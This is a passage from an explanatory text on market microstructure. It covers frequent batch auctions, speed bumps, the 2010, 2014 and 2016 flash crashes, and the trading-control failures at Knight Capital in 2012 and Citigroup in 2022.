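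Budish and colleagues want exchanges to stop treating time as continuous. Under their proposal, frequent batch auctions, an exchange would hold an auction every tenth of a second or so. Each one works like this:

1. Traders send, change or cancel orders during the interval, and nobody else sees them.
2. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares people want to buy and to sell at each price.
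3. If the highest bid is below the lowest offer, nothing trades and the orders wait for the next auction.
4. If they overlap, the exchange finds the single price at which the most shares can trade, and everybody who trades gets that price.
5. If too many orders sit at exactly that price, those left over from earlier auctions come first, and orders from the same interval share what remains in proportion to their size.
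6. The exchange publishes the price, the quantity traded and the total supply and demand.

In the earlier example, the market maker's stale quote offers 1,000 shares at $100.01 when news lifts their value to $100.05 each, which costs the market maker $40 on today's exchanges. Suppose five rivals can each react 10 microseconds sooner than the market maker.

In a batch auction held every tenth of a second, the market maker usually has time to cancel its quotes after news arrives. The rivals' head start matters only if the news arrives so late in the interval that they can still submit an order but the market maker can no longer cancel. That window lasts 10 of the interval's 100,000 microseconds, so the chance of news falling within it is one in 10,000.

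Even then, being early isn't enough. If all five rivals bid $100.02, any one of them could take all 1,000 shares by bidding $100.03, and another could outbid that. If they all end up bidding $100.04, that becomes the auction price, each rival gets 200 shares and the market maker loses $10. If they bid $100.05, it loses nothing. This competition on price benefits the market maker, who can then afford to quote a narrower spread. An ordinary customer who buys 200 shares on a quiet day still pays $100.01 or less, after a delay shorter than a blink.

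### Objections, and a test in Taiwan

Batching has drawbacks too, and they grow with the interval. Prices update only at each auction, so anyone who relies on them has to wait, including a market maker who wants to offset a trade in another market. The best interval may also differ between shares. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), which studies a similar question for blockchain trading, cites a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange widens spreads only if news is frequent relative to ordinary trading.

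A practical difficulty with auctions is that shares trade in many places. In the United States, an exchange generally may not complete a trade at a worse price than the best quote displayed elsewhere. If one exchange ran auctions while its rivals traded continuously, it would have to bring in their better-priced orders at the end of each interval, and some of those orders could disappear before it reached them.

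Traders seem to lose little when orders are batched over very short intervals. Jagannathan (2022) ran a sequence of real orders through simulated auctions one second apart and got nearly the same trades and prices as the continuous market. Because he held the orders fixed, his results can't show how traders would change their behavior under the new rules, and Budish and colleagues expect most of the benefit to come from that change. Jagannathan also observes that batch auctions "have not caught on" and calls for careful market experiments to find out why. Part of the reason may be that, as Aquilina and colleagues note, the firms that earn money from the speed race have a strong incentive to keep things as they are.

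The closest thing to a large experiment was Taiwan's move in the opposite direction, from auctions to continuous trading. The Taiwan Stock Exchange used auctions as its main trading method for years and shortened the interval between them four times between 2010 and 2014, according to *Call auction frequency and market quality* (2018). By the end, auctions took place about every five seconds. In March 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading, which it expected to be more efficient.

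In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) found that market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders rose substantially after the switch to continuous trading, as theory predicts. Other trading costs fell, but only enough to offset part of the increase. Trading volume rose, and the researchers think sniping was the likely cause.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and reports higher volume, narrower spreads and more stable prices. Citadel Securities is one of the world's largest market makers and has a commercial interest in continuous trading, which is a reason to read its study carefully but doesn't make it wrong. Both studies have a timing problem. Taipei Times (2020) reported that a sell-off had wiped out $340 billion of Taiwanese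 market value in the two weeks before the switch. The pandemic therefore makes any before-and-after comparison unreliable, and Hong Kong is an imperfect control.

Both find that volume rose, but if a fifth of trading consists of races, as in London, the increase could as easily reflect more sniping as a better market. Taiwan also did not test the proposal from Budish and colleagues, because its auctions were some 50 times further apart than the ones they suggest.

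*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a milder kind of auction in Europe, where several venues, including Cboe Europe, run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. These auctions grew after EU rules capped "dark" trading, in which orders stay hidden until they execute. Some of that growth probably came from investors who wanted a new place to hide large orders, so it is poor evidence that investors wanted protection from speed races.

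### Speed bumps

An exchange can also delay orders without grouping them. IEX, a US exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. This mainly protects orders whose prices IEX itself adjusts when other markets move, because its computer receives outside prices without the delay and can update those orders before a sniper reaches them. The delay alone doesn't help a market maker win the race to cancel an order, because the cancellation is delayed as long as the snipers' orders are.

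NYSE American, a smaller exchange, introduced a similar delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. According to *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026), frequent chances to snipe should attract fast firms that take quotes, while the risk of being sniped may lead fast market makers to post fewer quotes. A delay doesn't remove that risk if it leaves the sequence in which orders arrive unchanged.

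Other designs delay only the orders that would trade immediately, which gives market makers time to cancel their quotes first. Cboe proposed such a delay for its EDGA exchange in 2019, but the US securities regulator rejected it. The delay protects market makers from snipers, but it also lets them cancel when a pension fund's order is on its way, which makes their quotes less dependable for everybody.

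Exchanges could also sell priority openly, so that firms pay the exchange for first place instead of paying for faster equipment. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies this idea on blockchains, where racing traders' duplicate orders leave a public record. Selling priority could reduce the waste, but a market maker with a stale quote would still lose to whoever bought priority.

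### What a good average can hide

Depending on the exchange's rules, the same market-making program can save investors money or add to a costly race for speed. The firm running the program doesn't choose those rules, and if it alone quits the race, it loses money to rivals who stay in.

None of these studies shows how such programs behave in a market's worst few minutes. Brogaard and colleagues found that fast firms still pushed prices towards lasting values on the most volatile days of 2008 and 2009, but results for a whole day can mask a very bad quarter of an hour. The New York study covered about 65,000 minutes of trading, so ten minutes without quotes would barely change its averages. Unlike the old market makers, high-frequency firms generally have no formal duty to keep quoting, and they can withdraw in a fraction of a second.

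## How does a flash crash happen?

A flash crash is a very fast, deep price fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours. It can happen without bad news about the asset, if falling prices cause programs to sell more while there are few bids to absorb the selling. When many high-frequency firms withdraw their quotes at once, even modest selling can move prices a long way.

### Selling that leads to more selling

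Suppose an investor sells Q shares and each share sold lowers the price by λ dollars, so that the sale alone lowers it by λQ. (Here λ measures price impact. In the formula for selling a block of shares, it measured aversion to risk.) Some other holders have programs that sell when the price falls. A stop-loss order, for example, is a standing instruction to sell once the price reaches a set level. If these programs together sell φ more shares for each dollar of fall, a total fall of D dollars brings out φD extra shares:

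D = λ(Q + φD), so D = λQ / (1 − λφ)

Suppose the first sale lowers the price by $1. If λφ is 0.6, that drop triggers enough selling to lower the price another 60 cents, which triggers a further 36-cent drop, and so on, until the total drop approaches $2.50. If λφ is 0.9, the total approaches $10. If λφ is 1 or more, each drop is at least as large as the one before, and the price keeps falling until something outside the model stops it, such as new buyers or a trading pause.

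The same increase in λφ deepens the fall much more when λφ is already high. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds 11 cents to the fall, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds $5. A market can therefore absorb similar sales many times and then crash after a small change in conditions.

Market makers can cause such a change by withdrawing. Suppose that selling 100,000 shares lowers the price by $1 and that programs sell 60,000 more for each dollar of fall, which makes λφ 0.6. If a third of the waiting bids disappear and price impact rises in proportion, the first sale lowers the price by $1.50 instead. That raises λφ to 0.9 and the total fall from $2.50 to $15. If half the bids disappear, λφ is 1.2 and the price keeps falling without settling. Yet each market maker has good reasons to withdraw. Its program may have bought as much as its inventory cap allows, or the people running it may suspect that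 the sellers know something they don't.

The formula leaves out the buyers who eventually reverse the fall. An investor who thinks a share is still worth its old price will want to buy it at a discount, but needs time to notice the discount, check for news and decide, and programs can sell a great deal in that time.

### The futures market on 6 May 2010

The best-documented flash crash began in Chicago on May 6, 2010, in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index and was then worth about $55,000. The staffs of the US futures regulator (the CFTC) and securities regulator (the SEC) reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of their summary.

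This table shows losses since the previous day's close, using figures the SEC (2010) presented later that month. All times are p.m., New York time.

| Time | E-Mini futures | S&P 500 index | Fund tracking the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | −1.78% | −1.78% | −1.81% |
| 2:40 | −4.43% | −4.35% | −4.45% |
| Low, 2:45–2:47 | −9.18% | −8.58% | −10.12% |
| 3:00 | −5.12% | −4.90% | −5.05% |
| 4:00 | −3.48% | −3.30% | −3.37% |

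Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt. Waiting bids for E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. If price impact, λ, is inversely proportional to the value of waiting bids, it had more than doubled before the crash began.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale finished in about 20 minutes, at an average of 3,750 contracts a minute. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same company had combined trading by hand with several algorithms, some of which took account of price and time. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, or fewer than 250 a minute.

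A volume target can create its own feedback loop, because the program's sales add to the volume it is following. Suppose other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells changes hands once, its sales settle at about 2,000 a minute. If fast traders trade each of those contracts so quickly that it changes hands ten times within the minute, the program's sales settle at 18,000. These numbers are invented, but on 6 May the algorithm did sell faster as volume rose, even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

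High-frequency traders had helped to absorb the early selling, which left them with a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. From 2:41 through 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of them. Arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between related assets, were also buying the cheap futures, and they sold the matching shares or the fund that tracks the index. Their trades spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market. In those four minutes, both the E-Mini and the fund fell by about 3%.

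Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts to one another, which the regulators' staff compared to a game of hot potato. The waiting bids shrank to about $58 million, under 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7%. Those bids covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, which the large seller's program could sell in about 17 seconds at its average rate.

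At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that the safeguard takes effect when a cascade of stop orders would push the price outside a set range, then six index points in either direction. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened with an auction. Some of the selling pressure eased in those five seconds, buyers returned, and the price began to recover shortly afterwards. The large seller's program continued until about 2:51, selling more than half of its contracts after the low.

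### The crash in single shares

Prices of some individual shares became most extreme after the futures had started to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved beyond set thresholds, and the fall in the index triggered these stops at about 2:45. People then had to decide whether to restart the systems. According to the summary in MarketWatch, they worried that their price data might be wrong and that exchanges might later cancel trades, leaving them with half of a hedged position. Some also feared that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet.

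Some firms returned with wider spreads or smaller quotes, but a significant number left the market entirely. Others quoted by hand and could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Wholesale firms, which normally fill many small investors' orders from their own holdings, sent most of those orders to the exchanges instead, where there were very few bids.

Some of the remaining quotes were placeholders. Market makers had to quote both a bid and an offer at all times, and they could meet this requirement with "stub quotes", such as a bid of one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept. Market orders executed against these quotes, so some investors sold shares for a penny each and others paid as much as $100,000 a share. Stop-loss orders added to the selling.

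Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of the earlier price, and most securities had returned to normal prices by about 3:00. That evening, the exchanges cancelled only the trades that were at least 60% away, so a small investor whose stop-loss order had sold at half price could not get the sale reversed.

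### How much did one seller matter?

In the official account, the large sale triggered the crash in a market already under stress, and the sale's interaction with other trading programs then drained the remaining liquidity. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, objected even to that account. It called the sale a legitimate hedge and pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of volume while the program was running. It added that the program made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

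These percentages understate the seller's importance because volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. If fast traders pass one contract around ten times, volume rises by ten, but the contract still has no lasting owner. The sale is better compared with the gap between net selling by investors who wanted to reduce their holdings and net buying by those who wanted to increase them. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the first group sold over 80,000 contracts net, and the second bought about 50,000. The large seller accounted for about 35,000 of the sales, slightly more than the gap of 30,000. Without that seller, buying and selling would have been roughly equal, although some of those buyers probably came only because the price had fallen.

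The size of the order can't explain the crash by itself either. In the previous 12 months, investors had made two single-day sales at least as large in the same contract, including the same company's five-hour sale. Two differences in 2010 were the program's speed and the shortage of bids when it started, but we can't tell from a single event how much each contributed.

Analysts even disagreed about how the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it never traded against a bid. Economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. If Nanex were right, that would weaken the official account but not refute it, because posted offers also push prices down when they arrive faster than buyers.

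### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every regular E-Mini trade during the main trading hours of 6 May and the three days before, across more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but kept their net position very small compared with their volume. Of these, they labelled the 16 most active "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, "Market Makers". The labels depended only on the three earlier days, so an account kept its label even if it behaved differently during the crash.

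The researchers then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price, second by second. On the three earlier days, High Frequency Traders tended to buy in seconds when the price rose and sell in seconds when it fell. Market Makers tended to do the opposite. During the 13-minute fall, the Market Makers' pattern changed significantly, but the High Frequency Traders' did not.

A program can follow its usual rule and still make a crash worse. On all four days, the High Frequency Traders' combined holdings stayed within about 4,000 contracts in either direction, and the Market Makers' within 1,500. Holdings of that size are enough on an ordinary day, because a buyer soon arrives to take what they have bought. On 6 May they faced a gap of 30,000 contracts between sellers and buyers. The fast traders reached their normal limit and then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before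 the pause, as the price fell further.

High Frequency Traders also tended to take the last orders available at a price before it moved. On the earlier days, they made 34% of the sales that executed immediately against the best bid. Their share was 55% in the last 100 contracts before that bid fell and 15% in the first 100 afterwards. This resembles the sniping of stale quotes in the speed race. It may do little harm when the order book is full, but it can speed up each price drop when the book is nearly empty.

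In an earlier, more critical draft from 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published version mostly reports only that high-frequency traders' pattern didn't change. But a test that detects no change in 13 minutes of data doesn't prove that there was none. The researchers also had records only of completed trades, so they couldn't see who cancelled bids before anyone traded against them. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much fast traders contributed to the disappearance of waiting bids.

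### Broken links between markets

The same shares trade on many US exchanges, and arbitrageurs normally keep prices in line across them, which also spreads selling pressure. Suppose a trader sells 100,000 shares on one of two exchanges, and a sale of that size would lower the price by $1 on either exchange alone. If arbitrageurs buy on the first exchange and sell on the second, each exchange absorbs half of the sale and the price falls by 50 cents on both. If they stop, the price on the first exchange falls by the full dollar.

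Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer what they call "suggestive evidence" that a breakdown in the links between markets made the crash worse. The large seller then had to rely on bids in a single market, which they calculate can be extremely expensive. They write in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that share prices stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices stopped matching first also crashed first.

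That order of events suggests that the broken links were not only a result of the crash, but it doesn't prove this, because a shortage of bids could have driven arbitrageurs out of certain shares and then caused those shares to crash. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, found that how widely a security's trading was spread across venues helped explain which securities had the most extreme price moves.

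This account is compatible with much of the official one. While arbitrage worked, it relieved the futures market by moving some of the selling into shares. Once arbitrage failed, neither market could draw on the other's buyers. In the SEC's table, the index fund fell almost a percentage point further than the futures, which is a hint of this, although the two lows may have come at slightly different moments.

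### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US prosecutors brought 22 criminal charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders you intend to cancel. On the day of the crash, 6 May 2010, he had placed orders to sell about $200 million worth of E-Mini contracts. He replaced or changed the orders about 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC, which brought a civil case, said he was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders.

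A spoofing order isn't meant to trade, so it adds little or nothing to Q in the formula. It can still raise λ, because other traders who see what looks like a large supply for sale may lower or cancel their bids, leaving fewer to absorb genuine sales. Sarao could therefore have made the market more fragile without starting the crash.

It is doubtful how much Navinder Sarao contributed to the 2010 flash crash. Prosecutors alleged that he had manipulated prices since 2009, so spoofing alone did not reliably cause a crash. His orders that day were also small next to the $4.1 billion sale. Researchers who reconstructed the entire order book, millisecond by millisecond, considered it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, though they attached strong caveats to any claim about causes.

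Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement, after prosecutors emphasised how much he had cooperated. His guilty plea doesn't establish that he caused the crash.

### Treasury bonds in 2014 and sterling in 2016

Two later episodes help show which features of the 2010 crash are common to flash crashes. One was in the market for US government debt, and staff from five US agencies investigated it in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). The other was a sudden fall in the British pound against the dollar, which Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) of the Bank of England describe in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*.

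| | E-Mini futures, 6 May 2010 | Ten-year US Treasury notes, 15 October 2014 | Sterling, 7 October 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | Price fell over 5% in 4½ minutes | Yield fell 0.16 percentage points in six minutes, so the price rose | Price fell nearly 10% in about 40 seconds |
| Reversal | Nearly complete within about 25 minutes | Mostly complete within five minutes | Mostly complete within ten minutes |
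| Conditions | Fears about European debt | An hour after slightly weak US retail sales figures | Early trading in Asia, a quiet time of day |
| Main trigger | Probably one large sale | None found | None found |

The Treasury episode was a sudden rise in price rather than a fall. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, and a drop of 0.16 percentage points corresponds to a price rise of roughly 1.4%, which is large for one of the world's most heavily traded assets. The U.S. Department of the Treasury and the other agencies found no news and no unusually large order that could explain the move during those 12 minutes. The retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier and would normally have lowered the yield by only about 0.02 percentage points.

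Many investors had bet on higher interest rates, and some had been buying Treasury futures to close those bets as rates fell. The investigators thought this might explain part of the day's movement but not the sudden rise and reversal, because holdings changed only modestly in those minutes. They also found that waiting orders were about 20% of their usual amount, while trading volume was 6 to 10 times its average. A trader who looked only at volume would have thought the market was unusually liquid.

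Automated trading firms and banks both reduced liquidity. The trading firms kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller quantities, while the banks widened their spreads and for a time posted few or no offers in the main electronic market for the notes. Some of the trading firms' programs acted as market makers would, selling to buyers as the price rose, while others bought aggressively and added to positions they already held. These trades largely offset each other and the group's overall holdings barely changed, so anyone who looked only at the total could have missed both kinds of behaviour.

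Programs that kept quoting prices probably also prevented something worse. Treasury notes and futures continued to trade without large gaps between consecutive prices, and the trading venues didn't have to cancel any trades. The market for the notes had no circuit breakers, yet the price reversed, so a flash event can end without a trading pause.

The fall in sterling fits the formula more closely. It began just after midnight in London, when few traders were active. BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) identifies heavy selling by firms hedging options, along with stop-loss orders. If a bank has sold customers the right to sell it pounds at a fixed price, it loses money as the pound falls, and it typically protects itself by selling pounds. The further the pound falls, the more the bank has to sell. Both kinds of order belong in φ because people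 set the rule beforehand and the falling price determines when they sell.

People also contributed. Salmon (2017), then head of markets at the Bank of England, said in his speech *Market Functioning* that both human and automated traders had withdrawn liquidity when the price moved unexpectedly. Central Banking's *BIS fails to find single cause of sterling 'flash crash'* reports that inexperienced staff were another factor. The Independent adds that investigators couldn't rule out a typing error but had no hard evidence of one.

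In all three cases, liquidity fell sharply just when traders needed it, and prices largely recovered within half an hour. None followed news big enough to justify the price move. The single huge sale in 2010 now looks more like a peculiarity of that day, since no such order turned up in 2014. The one-cent trades also seem peculiar to that day, because they depended on stub quotes and on rules specific to US shares.

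### Is automation the cause?

These events happen so fast because the trading is automated. People typing orders could not have traded 27,000 contracts among a few firms in 15 seconds, and sterling's main fall lasted about as long as it takes to read a short paragraph. Speed can also make prices fall further, because programs can finish a round of selling before investors who want to buy have looked at a screen.

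Selling can feed on itself without automation. Stop-loss orders and hedging rules produce the same loop, only more slowly, when people carry them out by hand. US share prices fell by more than a fifth on one day in 1987, long before traders competed in microseconds. Sudden breakdowns occurred in US shares every year from 1993 to 2011, and 2010 did not have unusually many.

It is also hard to say what a less automated market would have done. Investigators study the days when something went wrong, and they can't compare 6 May 2010 with the same day under human market makers. People who took over that afternoon could cover only a few stocks, and some chose to leave the market. But the old specialists had duties to the market that fast firms in the E-Mini lacked. The U.S. Department of the Treasury and its partner agencies left open whether better liquidity on average comes with rare but severe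 disruptions.

According to the BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), flash events now occur in a wider range of markets but have generally been short and without immediate consequences for financial stability. The BIS is concerned that repeated episodes could undermine confidence in markets. An investor whose stop-loss order sells at the bottom also takes a permanent loss, even if the price recovers ten minutes later.

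The evidence is much clearer about particular delegated decisions than about automation in general. Someone at the mutual fund company chose an algorithm that relied only on trading volume, on a day when volume was a poor sign of liquidity. The company could have set a minimum price, which would have stopped the program from selling at the bottom, although nobody can know whether that would have prevented the crash.

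The automatic stops in the stock market are a harder problem because many firms had set similar ones, and one fall in the index triggered them together. It was reasonable for any one firm to stop trading when prices made no sense, and its absence alone would have mattered little. A firm could have tested its own stop thoroughly and found nothing wrong, because the harm came from many firms stopping at once.

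## What happens when one firm's algorithm goes wrong?

A flash crash involves many firms, and investigators often can't say which of them caused it. When a single firm's system fails, regulators can use that firm's records to reconstruct the failure almost minute by minute. They did so for Knight Capital, a US broker, in 2012 and for Citigroup's London trading arm in 2022. These cases show four kinds of fault: a wrong instruction, defective software, a missing limit, and a delay in stopping the trading. Both firms settled, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, so the published accounts give the regulators' version of events.

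### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received parent orders from other parts of the firm and sent child orders to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a program for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new router code so its customers could take part.

The software fault dated back years. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg sent smaller "child" orders until a counter showed that the original "parent" order had been filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier step in the router's program without retesting Power Peg, which could then no longer tell when to stop. In 2012, Knight wrote new code that reused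 the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would start the new function instead.

From 27 July, Knight copied the new code in stages to the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On the missed server, "yes" still started Power Peg.

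The customers' instructions were correct, but 212 of their orders reached the faulty code, and the router turned them into 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 companies. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. In 37 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the share price moved by more than 10%. The unwanted positions eventually cost the firm over $460 million.

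None of Knight's limits could stop the router. The unmatched trades collected in an account with a $2 million cap, but Knight hadn't connected the cap to anything that blocked orders. Another part of its system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but the router didn't receive that information. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those going in.

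Knight missed signs of the problem before trading began. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

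Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse, because the same flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used data left over from a weekend test to quote live prices. It fixed that system but didn't check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

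### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, the instruction was wrong. A client was selling futures on a world share index to the bank, and a trader wanted to offset part of the risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

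A display fault then hid the mistake. The trader checked only one field, which should have shown the basket's value. That field's price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, 65 were hard blocks. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed with one click. A second box showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The table shows what happened to the basket next, using FCA figures that don't sum exactly.

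| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected them (missing data or closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The execution algorithm, a VWAP program, worked as intended. It spread the sales over the day, so in just under 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders it had received. The slow schedule limited the damage by accident, and an algorithm set to finish quickly could have done far more.

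Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA concluded that the block would have cancelled every order. Citigroup added it for London 11 days after the incident.

Three groups could have stopped the sale sooner. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. A separate monitoring team, whose system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, raised the problem by email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

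A Citigroup trader noticed at 9:07 that the risk system showed a fast-growing bet against European shares. The trader needed several attempts to find the error and cancel the orders, finishing at 9:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the sale, although the FCA says only that the sale and the fall coincided.

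The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it another £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls since 2018. In Germany, BaFin announced a further fine of about €13 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The German unit had outsourced its monitoring to London, but BaFin held that the unit remained responsible, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024).

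### Ten million dollars a minute

Knight's loss works out at about $10.2 million for each minute of faulty trading, and Citigroup's at about $3.5 million. Each firm realised much of its loss only later, when it closed the unwanted positions, but those positions grew for as long as the program ran. The cost of a delay is therefore roughly

loss = loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

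An alert shortens only the time to notice. A limit that acts by itself removes the human part of all three.

Knight's unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold, grew by an average of $148 million a minute. At that pace, they would have passed the account's $2 million cap in about one second. The next table shows Knight's estimated loss under different ways of stopping, assuming positions and losses grew at a constant rate.

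| What stops the trading | Time | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic cap of $2 million on positions | 1 second | $0.1 million |
| Automatic cap of $100 million on positions | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| A person who responds to an alert in 5 minutes | 5 minutes | $51 million |
| A person as fast as Citigroup's trader | 14 minutes | $141 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |

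The true pace was probably slower at first, because the attempted fix spread the fault to more servers. Even so, a cap 50 times Knight's own would have prevented most of the loss. To match it, a person would have had to notice the problem, understand it and disconnect the router within 41 seconds.

More alerts would not have helped much. Knight's staff received 97 emails, and Citigroup's received 711 warnings and then hundreds more alerts. Many were accurate, but each was useful only if somebody read it, believed it and had the authority to act. Monitoring can still catch errors that nobody wrote a limit for, and Citigroup's trader found the mistake by looking at a screen.

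Automatic limits also block legitimate orders, because a cap that suits a quiet day may be too tight for a volatile one. Firms therefore have a reason to loosen limits when markets are turbulent, but little pressure to tighten them afterwards. In March 2020, Citigroup raised its threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price move to 15% because the pandemic had made markets more volatile, and it did not review the setting until after the 2022 error.

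### What each control catches and misses

No single limit would have caught both failures at every stage. The preamble to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU technical standard known as RTS 6, says more generally that different risks need different controls. Britain kept the standard after leaving the EU, as the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

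RTS 6 names specific controls, while the US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), mostly states what controls must achieve. A broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker itself must control these financial checks, review them every year and have its chief executive certify that they comply. The rule already applied to Knight in 2012, but the certificate Knight's chief executive had signed said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error.

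**Price collars** catch orders priced far from the market, such as one with a misplaced decimal point. They do little about a program that trades far too much at ordinary prices. Knight's collar stopped orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best price when the parent order arrived. It didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 of the orders that went wrong were of this type. Citigroup's control instead suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 15%. It stopped only 8 of the 284 orders, and the FCA found that the old 5% setting would have stopped more.

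Order-size caps catch typing errors only if they are close to what the desk normally trades. Citigroup's hard block allowed up to $2 billion for each stock in a basket, while the basket the trader intended averaged about $166,000 per stock. A basket of 349 orders just under the cap could have reached nearly $700 billion. Citigroup cut the cap to $250 million three days after the error, but without a separate limit on the whole basket, that would still allow $87 billion. A size cap would not have helped at Knight, where the average faulty trade was about 100 shares.

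A size cap can also lead to a new error if people work around it badly. In May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction with no price limit, but they didn't see that the exchange had rejected the sale until the auction was over. The one-sided purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

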